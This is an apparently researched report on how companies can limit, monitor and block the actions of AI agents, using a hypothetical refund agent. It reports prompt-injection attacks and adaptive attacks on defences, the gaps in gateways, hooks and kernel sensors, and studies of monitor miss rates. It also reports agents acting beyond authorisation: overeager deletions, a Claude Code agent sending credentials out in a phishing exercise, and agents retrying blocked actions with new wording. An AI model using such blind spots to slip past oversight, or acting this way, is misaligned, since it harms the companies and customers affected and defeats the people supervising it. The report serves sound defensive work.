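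New documentation doesn't change existing roles, so a company that has ever used the starter toolkit should check which roles its agents run under and replace any that the toolkit created.

### The agent's own identity or its user's permissions

It is not settled whether an agent should have its own permissions or inherit those of the person it works for. Google and OpenAI support both approaches.

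Companies have already decided what each employee may see and do. An agent that uses an employee's account can't exceed those limits, and nobody has to maintain a second set of permissions. But employees usually have far more access than any single task needs. If a manager asks an agent to summarise one complaint and the complaint contains planted instructions, the attacker can try to use everything the manager can reach. The logs may also record the agent's actions under only the manager's name.

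An agent with its own identity can have just the permissions its job requires. It can run overnight, and the company can shut off its access without locking out an employee. The drawback, as with OpenAI's shared accounts, is that anyone who can trigger the agent can use its permissions. If ten teams use one agent, it tends to end up with every permission that any of them needs.

*Google Vertex AI agents still need cloud neutral authorization*, from the industry group NHIMG, argues that companies need both the agent's identity and the user's authority, and shouldn't merge them. The agent's identity proves which agent is acting, and the user's authority determines what it may do for that user. A strict version of this approach would allow an action only if both the agent and the user have permission for it. Google's logs show both identities when an agent acts for a user, so an investigator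 can at least tell them apart afterwards.

I expect inherited permissions to work reasonably well for an assistant whose user is present, provided the agent gets only part of the user's access. The refund agent needs its own identity because the customers who write to it have no accounts in the payment system. The retailer can still limit each session to one customer's orders.

### Narrower permissions for the refund agent

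Suppose the retailer set up the agent in a hurry, with the head of support's mailbox, an administrator's login for the order database and a payment key with full rights. It could narrow them as follows:

| Broad permission | Narrow permission | What the cut prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and change all orders | Read orders only | Altered or deleted orders | The agent reads every order |
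| Run any query on the orders | Look up the sender's own orders, with no export function | Bulk theft of customer records | Someone who takes over a customer's mailbox sees that customer's orders |
| Use every payment function | Refund to the original card only | Payments to an attacker's card or account | Undeserved refunds to the card that paid |
| Refund any amount | Refund up to €200 per order, with a daily total | Very large refunds and claims split into several payments | Small undeserved refunds, up to the daily total |
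| Use the head of support's mailbox | Use a separate support mailbox and reply only to the sender | Access to her private mail and messages to third parties | A reply that tells the sender too much |

The limits only work if the model can't change the values they depend on. If the model fills in the customer's address for a lookup, a planted instruction can make it fill in someone else's. The lookup tool should instead take the address from the mail system, after that system has checked that the sender didn't forge it.

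The payment tool has to keep a running total for each order, or the agent could still split a large claim into smaller refunds. A daily limit across all orders matters even more. If 400 orders are eligible for refunds, a cap of €200 per order still allows losses of €80,000 in one night. A daily limit of €2,000 reduces the maximum loss to that amount.

Vendors' controls can enforce some of these cuts before a call reaches the retailer's tools. OpenAI's Agents API accepts a list of permitted tools for each MCP server, so the retailer can include the order lookup and leave out the export function. AWS offers detailed rules at its gateway, and its *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* requires separate roles for running the gateway and managing those rules. The agent should have no access to the management role, because it could be manipulated into raising its own refund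 limit.

Each limit also blocks some legitimate work. The agent can't look up an order for a customer who writes from a new address, and refunds for a failed courier delivery round could use up the €2,000 before lunch. The retailer can base the limits on its past refunds and send the remaining cases to an employee. The agent should not have access to that employee's payment login.

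## Which of an agent's actions can a platform see?

Narrow permissions limit how much money the refund agent can lose in a night, but they don't record what it did. If a customer disputes a refund on Monday, someone has to find the e-mail, the order lookup and the payment behind it. They can find only what the recording software captured, which depends on where it sits in the system. Its position also limits what the retailer can block, because a control can't stop an action that doesn't pass through it.

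### Four records of one refund

Suppose at 02:14 the agent reads a complaint about a missing parcel, looks up the order, runs a short script on an attached spreadsheet and refunds €40. The retailer or its vendor could record these actions in four places.

On a hosted platform, the harness writes each step to the vendor's event log. Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* describes this log in Claude Managed Agents, where developers and administrators can read the model's thinking, every tool call with its input and result, and any changes the agent made to its stored memory. For the refund, the log would contain the e-mail, the order number, the €40 amount and the payment system's reply, making it the best record of why the agent paid. For the script, though, it would contain only the command and the text returned, so it wouldn't show which files the script opened.

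An agent gateway is a proxy between the agent and its tools. It receives the refund request as the harness sends it, with the tool's name, the order number and the amount, and it can also record the reply. It usually has no copy of the e-mail, because the text for the model travels by another route. The script doesn't pass through the gateway either.

Hooks are points in the harness's loop where it runs extra code, typically just before or after a tool call. Like a gateway, a hook can record the tool's name and arguments, but it can also record the conversation that led to the call. It also covers tools on the same machine, whose calls never cross a network. If a tool call starts a script, though, the hook records nothing more until the script finishes.

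The operating-system kernel is the lowest of the four. On Linux, security products often record events there with eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), which lets an administrator run small programs inside the kernel without modifying it. The administrator attaches a program to a type of event, such as opening a file, starting a process or making a network connection. The kernel checks that the program is safe and runs it each time the event occurs. The program can record which process caused the event, and some programs can also block the event.

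A kernel record of an agent running a script would be detailed, listing every file the script opened and every program it started. If the agent issued a refund, the record would show only that a certain process connected to the payment provider's address at, say, 02:14. It would not include the amount or order number, because the harness encrypts the request before handing it to the kernel. The record would also include backups, software updates and any other activity on the machine.

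A sensor's usefulness also depends on whose kernel it monitors. On a platform like Claude Managed Agents, the refund request never passes through the sandbox, so a sensor there would record the script but not the refund. Customers normally can't install sensors on the vendor's machines anyway.

### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, set out to measure how much a control misses in each position. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and eight placements of a control:

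- no control at all
- a gateway in front of remote tools
- the same gateway, plus a firewall that blocks all other outbound connections
- a gateway and firewall as before, with calls to local tools also going through the gateway
- the harness's own permission system
- the permission system plus a gateway
- a policy engine inside the harness's process
- the kernel

They worked out whether the control would check the action for each path and placement. The table gives their results for four of the placements. "Blocked" means the firewall stops the action without any policy decision, and "depends" means the answer varies with how a company connects the parts.

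| How the action takes effect | Gateway for remote tools | Gateway for all tools, plus firewall | Harness permissions | Kernel, in principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool inside the harness changes only the harness's memory | No | No | Yes | No |
| A tool inside the harness opens files or connections itself | No | No | No | Yes |
| The harness starts another program, such as a shell | No | No | Yes | Yes |
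| Agent code opens its own network connection | No | Blocked | No | Yes |
| Agent code goes through a helper program on the same machine | No | No | No | Yes |
| The harness calls a remote tool over the web | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The harness calls a local tool through a pipe | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The harness calls a local tool through another local channel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One tool calls another tool | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
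| The agent delegates to a second agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| The agent gives a job to a scheduler or background service | No | No | No | Depends |
| A program keeps running after the tool call has ended | No | No | No | Yes |
| The harness acts on the model's text without a tool call | No | Depends | No | Yes |
| The harness asks a tool server for something other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
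| A tool server sends a request back to the harness | No | No | No | Yes |

A plain gateway reliably checks one path, harness permissions check five, and a kernel control could check 13. The kernel control can't check changes within the harness's memory, because they don't involve the kernel. Whether it catches a scheduled job depends on which events it watches.

Monitors outside the kernel, such as those in the harness or at a gateway, all miss five kinds of activity: file and network operations by the harness's own tools, local helper programs, scheduled jobs, programs that keep running after their tool call ends, and requests from a tool server. For example, a malicious spreadsheet might get the refund agent's script to leave a program running in the background. The harness approved the script at the start, but neither the harness nor a gateway checks what the program does an hour later.

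According to the study, combining a gateway with harness permissions checks the same five paths as harness permissions alone, because every remote tool call that reaches the gateway has already passed through the harness. The combination still misses the background program, which passes through neither control, but it gives the company a second look at those remote tool calls, including the exact request sent over the network.

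Combining controls below the kernel can add coverage as well as detail. By Toyoda and colleagues' own analysis, a firewall blocks direct connections that harness permissions miss, and a gateway can catch one tool calling another if the company routes the inner call through it. Their conclusion that combining these controls adds detail but no coverage is true of the five paths that all the controls miss, but a little too strong as a general rule.

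### What the measured runs found

The researchers then built all eight placements and ran the same 15 actions on each. They replayed recorded actions instead of letting a language model choose them, so every run was identical. Tracee, an eBPF sensor, recorded what happened in the kernel, and the researchers checked each control's log against that record. If a log listed an action as refused, they looked for traces of the action in the kernel before accepting the entry as correct. Each control also had to refuse a test action before the run began, because a gateway that had started but wasn't yet enforcing its rules would have appeared to miss everything.

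Most of the controls were real products. The main gateway came from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and the kernel control was ActPlane, which enforces rules with eBPF.

Together, harness permissions and a gateway checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. Those eight were file writes, program launches, direct connections and credential reads, and all of them took effect without a policy decision.

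ActPlane also missed eight of the 15 actions, but not the same eight. It missed all seven tool calls and a message sent over UDP, a network protocol that its hooks don't fully cover. It checked the remaining seven actions, allowing six and killing one program as it started. A kernel control checks only the events its developers chose to cover, so the theoretical figure of 13 paths is a poor guide to what a particular product checks. ActPlane failed to load on two other versions of the Linux kernel, so the researchers had to use a specific version for that run.

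The UDP message is the only action that both arrangements missed. Together, they would have checked the other 14 of the 15 actions, although none of the eight placements combines them. This supports the researchers' advice to pair a control in the harness with one in the kernel.

The runs covered only four of the 15 paths: remote tool calls, local tool calls, direct network connections, and file or process operations outside the tool-call channel. The other entries in the table are based on reasoning about the designs. The study also measures only whether an action reached a control, so it would count a fraudulent refund as checked even if the gateway approved it.

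The list of paths is also a judgement, which the researchers reached in discussion with two language models, and dividing the paths differently would change the totals. One of the five paths that escape everything below the kernel looks doubtful. The study's example is Claude Code's built-in file tools, but at launch Claude Code asked for permission before every write. The harness can evidently check the request to write a file, even if it doesn't observe the write itself.

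The totals also don't reflect how often an agent uses each path. A gateway covers only one path out of 15, but if the payment tool is remote, every legitimate refund takes that path. This makes a gateway a sensible place to check refund amounts, though a bad place to look for a malicious script.

Most products that companies can buy are gateways. The researchers sorted existing systems into the eight placements, relying mostly on documentation, and gateways were the largest group. They put the tool gateway in Microsoft's Agent 365 among those with the narrowest coverage. ActPlane was the only kernel-level policy control on their list.

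### Sysdig's seven processes

Sysdig sells kernel-level monitoring for agents. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports the company's claim that the kernel records about seven processes carrying out each action in an agent's log. Sysdig calls this an early insight from its product and gives no sample size, list of agents or method.

If the figure is right, it mostly shows how little detail an agent's log records. It doesn't mean that agents hide six actions out of seven, because a single shell command often starts several small programs, and a harmless script could produce the same ratio. The missing detail is still a problem for investigators, since one of the seven processes may have read a password file.

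Loris Degioanni, Sysdig's technology chief, argues that an agent's own account of its work isn't evidence. He has a point about the summaries that models write for their users, but on most platforms the harness writes the log, and a model can't easily falsify a tool call that the harness carried out. The log is more likely to mislead when a script does more than its command suggests. Sysdig's product compares the log with the processes that ran and treats a mismatch as a warning sign. It also collects data from inside the harness, because a list of processes doesn't show what the agent was trying to do.

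Sysdig says the product also covers managed agent platforms that its customers don't own. A buyer should ask what the product records on those platforms, because a customer normally has no access to the platform vendor's kernel.

### Why a virtual machine blinds EDR

Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software to monitor the processes on employees' computers. When their security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they asked why their EDR couldn't see inside it. Cowork ran in a virtual machine with its own kernel, while the EDR monitored the computer's main kernel. Anthropic's engineers explain that Cowork looks like "an opaque hypervisor process" from the main kernel. The EDR could detect that the virtual machine was running, but not which programs were running in it.

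Other strong forms of isolation also limit what a sensor on the host can record. The sensor can follow each process in an ordinary container, but it gets only a partial record of code running under gVisor and can't follow the processes inside a microVM. A company that controls the microVM could install a second sensor inside it, but an attacker who took over the microVM's kernel could switch that sensor off.

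Cowork's agent loop and local MCP servers now run outside the virtual machine, so endpoint detection and response (EDR) software should be able to observe both as ordinary programs on the computer. Anthropic moved the servers partly because they had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine. EDR still cannot observe the code that the model writes, which runs inside the virtual machine.

Anthropic lets customers export Cowork's event logs to make up for the blind spot. Its engineers describe exports that administrators fetch afterwards, and acknowledge that these don't amount to live monitoring. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* instead promises a real-time stream to the customer's SIEM. The two accounts probably describe different stages of the product, and a stream shortens the delay.

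The activity stream that Cowork exports doesn't replace endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which observes the machine directly and can kill a suspicious process. The stream contains only what Cowork reports, and an administrator reading it can't stop a command that has already finished. According to Anthropic, the exporting software runs by default on the employee's own computer and uses its network connection, so the record also depends on that computer working properly.

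By default, the stream from current versions of the desktop app contains only metadata, such as the fact that a tool ran, whether it succeeded and how long it took. To get prompts, replies and the arguments of tool calls, the company has to set a policy on each device. Without this policy, the record of a call to an MCP server omits even the names of the server and the tool. If an employee used Cowork to issue the €40 refund, the SIEM would by default record a successful tool call and little else. The policy has no effect on scheduled tasks in the cloud or on sessions that employees start on the web or a phone, which always send only metadata.

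Some older versions sent the content automatically. Niemi, in a guide for the search company Elastic, still says that Cowork includes full details without further setup. A company that followed such advice could lose the content when its computers update, and any SIEM rule that searches prompts for suspicious text would then stop finding anything. Security teams should test these rules after each update, because a rule returns the same empty result whether the content is missing or no prompt is suspicious.

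### What reaches the customer's SIEM

Besides the stream, Anthropic offers full transcripts for download, as *Retrieve session transcripts* describes. OpenAI documents its exports separately for each product. *Observability and usage* covers the Agents API, *Running Codex safely* covers the coding agent, and *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024, updated in December 2025) covers ChatGPT workspaces. Levi reviewed Google's exports in July 2026 and also found that OpenAI's compliance data covers Workspace Agents. Microsoft's product overview lists the functions of Agent 365.

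| Product | What the customer can get | Route out | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork event stream | Prompts, tool calls, approvals, errors | Anthropic's software pushes it over OpenTelemetry | Metadata only, unless the company turns on content |
| Claude Cowork and Claude Code transcripts | Prompts, replies, tool calls, text results | The customer downloads them, usually minutes later | Enterprise plan only |
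| Claude Managed Agents | Turns, model requests, tool uses | OpenTelemetry tracing | The customer has to set it up |
| OpenAI Agents API | Live events, saved steps, traces | A live stream, or traces in an OpenTelemetry format | No notice when a command's output is incomplete |
| OpenAI Codex | Prompts, approvals, tool results, allowed and refused connections | OpenTelemetry, or OpenAI's compliance platform | The compliance platform is for Enterprise and Edu customers |
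| ChatGPT Workspace Agents | Each agent's configuration, updates and runs | OpenAI's compliance platform | 30 days' retention |
| Google's agent platform | Metrics, logs, step-by-step traces | OpenTelemetry to Google Cloud's monitoring service, and from there to a SIEM | In preview in July 2026 |
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Agent logs in Defender, audit records in Purview | Exports for legal and internal investigations | No feed to other companies' SIEMs in the overview |

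Codex's list includes a record of each connection that its network proxy allowed or refused, which most of the others lack. A refused connection to an unknown server at night is more suspicious than a successful tool call. Google's gateway can log forbidden connections without blocking them, so a company can find out which legitimate work a rule would break before enforcing it.

Microsoft's approach suits companies that already investigate incidents in Defender, where analysts can search agent activity alongside their alerts. Companies that use another vendor's SIEM should have Microsoft demonstrate a working feed to it before they buy.

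Retention periods vary widely. Anthropic keeps transcripts of sessions on employees' computers for six years by default, while OpenAI's compliance platform, as of spring 2026, kept its logs for 30 days and left longer storage to the customer. If the retailer ran its agent in a ChatGPT workspace and noticed a pattern of false claims after two months, it would need its own copies of the logs to investigate the earliest refunds. Recording may also start later than a buyer assumes. According to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*, the company's feed of logins, file activity and administrative changes begins only when an organisation first enables the Compliance API and omits earlier events.

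Anthropic's transcripts also leave out Claude Code's cloud sessions, as well as sessions where a developer logs in to Claude Code with an API key from Anthropic's developer console or uses it through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. A company could therefore have complete transcripts for its office staff but none for the programmers whose agents have access to its servers. Anthropic warns that even the transcripts it does provide record only the exchange with Claude, "not what occurred on the device". If a script read a local file and never passed the contents to the model, the transcript wouldn't show it.

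More complete logs create a privacy problem. Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in its transcripts, so if a company copies the transcripts into a SIEM, everyone with access to the SIEM can read that data. Similar logs for the refund agent would include customers' names, addresses and complaints. The retailer should restrict who can open those logs, or remove the addresses before storing the logs.

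The retailer's payment provider also keeps its own list of refunds, which doesn't depend on the agent's vendor. Every morning, the retailer can compare this list with the exported log, much as the guardscope researchers compared each control's log with the kernel's record. A refund with no matching tool call would mean someone had reached the payment system by a path the platform doesn't record.

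## How do platforms detect and block harmful actions, and how much do they miss?

A gateway must allow or block each call it receives, such as the 02:14 refund request. It can err by allowing a harmful call (a miss) or blocking a legitimate one (a false alarm). A control that blocks every call misses nothing, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

Products use fixed rules, scanners for planted instructions, models that compare an action with its purpose, and alerts on unusual behaviour. Many combine several of these.

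### Fixed rules on tools and arguments

A rule engine compares each tool call with a written policy before the call runs. The retailer could write its €200 refund limit in Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 200 };
```

The rule applies to any agent (the principal) and any order (the resource). Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule. Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent, can express the same limit. With either language, the wording of an e-mail can't change the result. But the engine can only use the data that other software passes to it. To enforce a daily refund limit, it needs the retailer's software to add up the day's earlier refunds and supply the sum.

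According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), the rule system AgentSpec can block an action, prompt the user, or substitute a different action.

The simplest policy is a list of allowed tools. It doesn't block harmful arguments, as in the example from *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) where an allowed transfer tool is called with an amount above the limit. *Sapien* (2026) compared such lists with an engine, also called Sapien, that restricts arguments too. It tested both on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks with planted instructions, and assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls the model completely and can make any call the policy permits. A list of the tools each task needed blocked 83–87% of 949 attacks, while the Sapien engine blocked 93–95%.

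On a second benchmark, the attackers' goals required only tools that the task itself needed. Sapien blocked 65% of these 212 attacks, and the tool list blocked 32%. The refund agent faces the same problem, because its job is to issue refunds and an attacker wants one. Most attacks that got past Sapien were what the researchers call semantic, which roughly means that the call was permitted but its content was harmful. Others exploited careless rules, such as one that restricted which payment the agent could edit but not who the new recipient could be.

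Strict rules also block useful work. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into rules and reduced attack success on one set of AgentDojo tasks from 46.5% to zero, but the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks fell by 8.3 percentage points, or four of 48 runs. Removing tools in advance for a whole task lowered the completion rate by more than twice as much and still let 11.8% of attacks succeed. *AgentBouncer* (2026) tested AgentSpec on programming agents and found that 29% of attacks succeeded and 26% of harmless tool calls failed. The harmless calls failed mainly because a rule blocked the Python interpreter, which such agents use constantly.

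These figures come from fixed sets of attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) also tested attacks designed for the defence in place. The defence was Progent, an open-source engine that checks tool names and arguments, and the agent ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. It uses a language model to update its rules during a task, so the researchers disguised the malicious action as a routine, pre-approved step, hoping this model would permit it. Only 2.6% of the disguised attacks succeeded, possibly because the softer wording also made the agent less likely to follow the malicious instructions.

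The result is encouraging, but it comes from testing one weak model with one handwritten attack template, and the researchers' firm builds security tools of this kind. They didn't test attacks that use only permitted tools, which were the most successful kind against Sapien. With Progent, the agent completed 27% of its tasks under attack, down from 45%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

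Letting a model choose the rules adds a weakness. In *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), attackers had 100 tries per scenario. None succeeded when the researchers supplied the correct policy, but when a language model selected it, attackers succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios. The refund agent does the same job every day, so the retailer can write the agent's few rules by hand.

### Scanning for planted instructions

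Scanners such as Google's Model Armor check text before it reaches the agent's model. Anthropic also uses a scanner in Claude Code's auto mode, where automated checks replace most permission requests. If a tool result looks suspicious, the scanner adds a warning to it. The model still receives any instruction an attacker planted in the result, so the protection depends on the model heeding the warning.

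Scanners do much worse once attackers can adapt to them. Narisetty and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks beat most of the defences, including Model Armor, more than 90% of the time. Databases once had a similar problem with malicious queries, which engineers solved by setting a query's structure before inserting the user's text. That remedy isn't available for ordinary language, which has no grammar that separates instructions from data. *AutoDojo* (2026), which automatically rewrites injections, tested ten defences and found that some still gave protection, especially those that restrict the system around the model.

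Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions. Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, but the figure rose to 5–6% when attackers had 100 adaptive attempts. An attacker could make 100 attempts against the refund agent by sending 100 e-mails, which would cost almost nothing.

There are newer figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, in July 2026:

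| Model | Mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, average | No permission checks | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex's automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, so most of their protection evidently came from the models themselves. But Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Opus 4.7 and didn't adapt them to the newer models, so the zero doesn't show an improvement on the 5–6%. With only 72 distinct scenarios, the zero is also compatible with attacks working in up to about 4% of such scenarios. OpenAI updated its automatic review after the test.

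### Comparing an action with its purpose

A platform can also check whether a proposed action fits the task. Google offers a check of this kind called Semantic Governance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains in detail how its version works:

1. Actions with little potential for damage skip the check. They include reading files and editing files in the project folder.
2. For other actions, such as shell commands and calls to external tools, a separate model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive tool results, which may contain planted text, or the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision.
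3. The model gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking.
4. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again, this time with written reasoning.
5. If it still objects, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over or the session ends.

On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second pass reduced this to 0.4%. The second pass also raised the miss rate on overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting something it judged to be in the way.

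The 83% catch rate comes from 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 70% and 91%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, the check missed 5.7%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), for instance, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Similarly, if the refund agent's instructions are to settle complaints quickly, a checking model might treat that as consent to a €600 refund.

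Anthropic has since strengthened the check. Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into real programming sessions, and the check's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks differ from the 52 earlier cases, so the drop doesn't show that the 17% miss rate on those cases has improved.

The check may do much worse when the limits of a user's permission are unclear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test that placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions and blocked about 20% of the permitted ones. This is a second-hand account of an artificial test of an older model, Sonnet 4.6, but it suggests that the 83% depends heavily on how clear the user's instructions are.

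Other checking models have similar trade-offs. *AgentBouncer* compared several on programming agents. One based on LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, let few attacks through, but only because it refused most tool calls. Another inspected events while tools ran but couldn't read a request's web address or content. It judged the connection to the attacker safe in 32 of 100 network attacks.

*TACT-Bench* (2026) uses a retail setting close to the refund agent's and adapts two defences. One applies fixed checks to a tool call's arguments, the database and earlier tool results. In the other, a language model also reads the whole conversation. The fixed checks can miss a violation that shows only in the conversation, such as when a customer changes his story. The language model could catch that, but if it produces an error, the call goes through unchecked. For refunds, the retailer should want the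 call blocked instead.

### Anthropic's phishing exercise

In February 2026, Anthropic's security testers attacked Claude Code through a user. A researcher e-mailed an employee what looked like a colleague's request to run a prompt in Claude Code, and the employee ran it. Along with ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions for Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. When the testers repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

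A check based on intent compares the action with what the user asked for. Here there was no mismatch to detect, because the user had unknowingly asked for the transfer. Anthropic's engineers think a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. They conclude that only limits on the environment could have stopped the transfer: egress control, and limits on file access that keep the credentials out of reach.

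By August 2026, Anthropic had added a category of actions that auto mode is designed never to approve, even if the user asks. One is sending secrets to an outside destination. The rule doesn't depend on intent, so it should help prevent such transfers if the checking model recognises them.

The refund agent has this problem with every e-mail. If the retailer's software passes a customer's complaint to the checking model as the user's message, the model treats the customer, who may be an attacker, as the person who authorises refunds. To prevent this, the retailer has to give the model its own refund policy as the authority on refunds and label the e-mail as untrusted. Even then, the model can detect a false claim about a missing parcel only if it can compare the claim with the courier's records.

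### Unusual behaviour and repeated attempts

Platforms can detect unusual behaviour by comparing an agent's actions with its normal activity. For example, a retailer whose agent normally issues about 30 refunds a night, mostly under €60, might set an alert for 90 refunds in a night or ten to one address block. This can reveal a suspicious pattern even when each refund looks legitimate. However, the platform first needs a record of normal activity, and it can mistake a rise in refunds caused by a courier strike for fraud. Attackers can also avoid detection by working slowly enough to stay below the thresholds. Alerts often arrive after the money has gone, so they are more useful for shortening an attack than for preventing its first losses.

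A simpler version keeps a record of what the platform has already blocked. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source monitor that detects when an agent retries a forbidden action with different wording or another tool. In a test on 60 cases, 12.7% of attacks succeeded against the complete system and 19.3% succeeded without this record.

ClawSentry combines most of the methods described so far to protect agents against malicious skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. It reviews each skill before first use, applies fixed rules to every action, and sends only unclear cases to language models. Across five agent setups, it reduced the attack success rate from 33.5–49.7% to 9.1–15.0%. With harmless skills, the agents still completed 98.7% of their tasks.

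Wang and colleagues used the benchmark publishers' figures for unprotected agents instead of measuring their own. In a smaller comparison, they tested agents both with and without ClawSentry, and attack success fell from 58% to 9%, so their use of published figures probably doesn't explain the improvement. Simple pattern rules only reduced attack success to 57% in the same comparison. None of the attacks took ClawSentry's design into account, so an attacker who studied it might do considerably better.

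### One tool call through Microsoft Defender

Suppose the retailer registers its agent with Agent 365 and connects its e-mail tool through Microsoft's gateway. A planted instruction gets the agent to send customer addresses to a stranger. Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of Defender's check at this gateway in April. The call would take roughly this course:

1. The agent requests the e-mail tool, with the stranger's address and the customer data as arguments. The request goes to the gateway. Defender's check covers only calls that take this route.
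2. Before running the tool, the gateway describes the call to Defender through a webhook, an automatic web request from one program to another. For Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, Microsoft lists what this message contains: the arguments, the results of earlier steps, details of the user, and other metadata.
3. Defender assesses the call. As Trent, who writes a newsletter on Microsoft security, explains, the default rule only records suspicious calls and lets them run. To stop this e-mail, the retailer must have created a blocking rule, for example against contact with untrusted domains.
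4. If the rule applies, the e-mail never leaves. Defender stores the event where analysts can search for it. According to Microsoft, Defender also reports blocked actions in alerts.
5. Defender groups the alert with related signals from other Microsoft security products into one incident. An analyst can then search for other calls by the same agent, using a query that Microsoft provides, and look for the complaint that started it.

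It is worth asking Microsoft whether two conditions in Copilot Studio also apply to the gateway. In November 2025, Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that if Defender did not respond within one second, the agent carried on as if it had approval. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* warns that if an administrator hasn't set up the connection to Microsoft 365, Defender still blocks suspicious calls but shows no alerts. The retailer would then be protected from that one e-mail but would not know that someone was attacking it.

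Defender checks coding agents on employees' computers through hooks in the agent's own loop. According to Microsoft, it checks the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each tool's response. This feature, also in preview, supports Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode, which records detections without blocking anything, to find out how accurate they are. That is sensible, especially since Microsoft's overviews of these checks give no miss rate or false-alarm rate.

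### Ten harmful actions in a million

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a large company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and a detector catches 83% of harmful actions and flags 0.4% of harmless ones. It would catch about eight of the ten harmful actions and flag about 4,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 500 would be real. If an analyst needs two minutes to review each alert, the false alarms would take about 133 hours a day.

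The rates are from auto mode and are used here as an illustration. Anthropic measured them on programming work, using two different sets of actions. The figure of ten harmful actions is an assumption.

The company could instead screen only payments and messages to outsiders, and let fixed rules handle the rest. Suppose this leaves 20,000 actions, including nine of the ten harmful ones:

| What the detector screens | Harmful actions caught, on average | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
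|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 actions, 0.4% false alarms | 8.3 | 4,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 20,000 risky actions, 0.4% false alarms | 7.5 | 80 | 1 in 12 |
| 20,000 risky actions, 4% false alarms | 7.5 | 800 | 1 in 110 |

The second row cuts the analysts' work to under three hours but ignores one harmful action entirely. This estimate may be too optimistic, because risky actions are harder to judge than file searches and probably have a higher false-alarm rate. In the stress test that BestHub summarises, the false-alarm rate rose from 20% to 32% when the researchers counted only actions that reach auto mode's checking model. The last row assumes a rate ten times higher, and the result is still much better than screening everything.

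ClawSentry also screens events in stages. In one set of runs, it checked 8,310 events with rules and sent 1,036 of them to a language model. Only 114 received the most thorough review.

A company can accept more false alarms from a control that makes the agent try another way than from one that sends every case to its security team. In auto mode, for example, a false alarm usually leads to one retry, and no analyst has to read it. The refund agent, however, often has no other way to do its job, so a blocked refund leaves a customer waiting until an employee looks at it.

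### How well people review an agent's actions

Claude Code users approve nearly all of the agent's permission requests. They approved 93% in Anthropic's earlier count and 97% by August 2026. This doesn't prove carelessness by itself, since most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But many users had stopped reviewing requests altogether, as a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

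Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. During a coding task, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so real employees may be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default. Still, the gap is too large for either reason to explain easily.

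Claude Code's sandbox cuts approval requests by 84%, which would turn 50 into eight and helps keep reviewers in the part of the session where they are most alert. But even the alert testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fewer requests alone won't make approval reliable.

The kind of question users are asked probably also affects how often they say no. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes work they care about, while a permission request often shows a command they have to figure out. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

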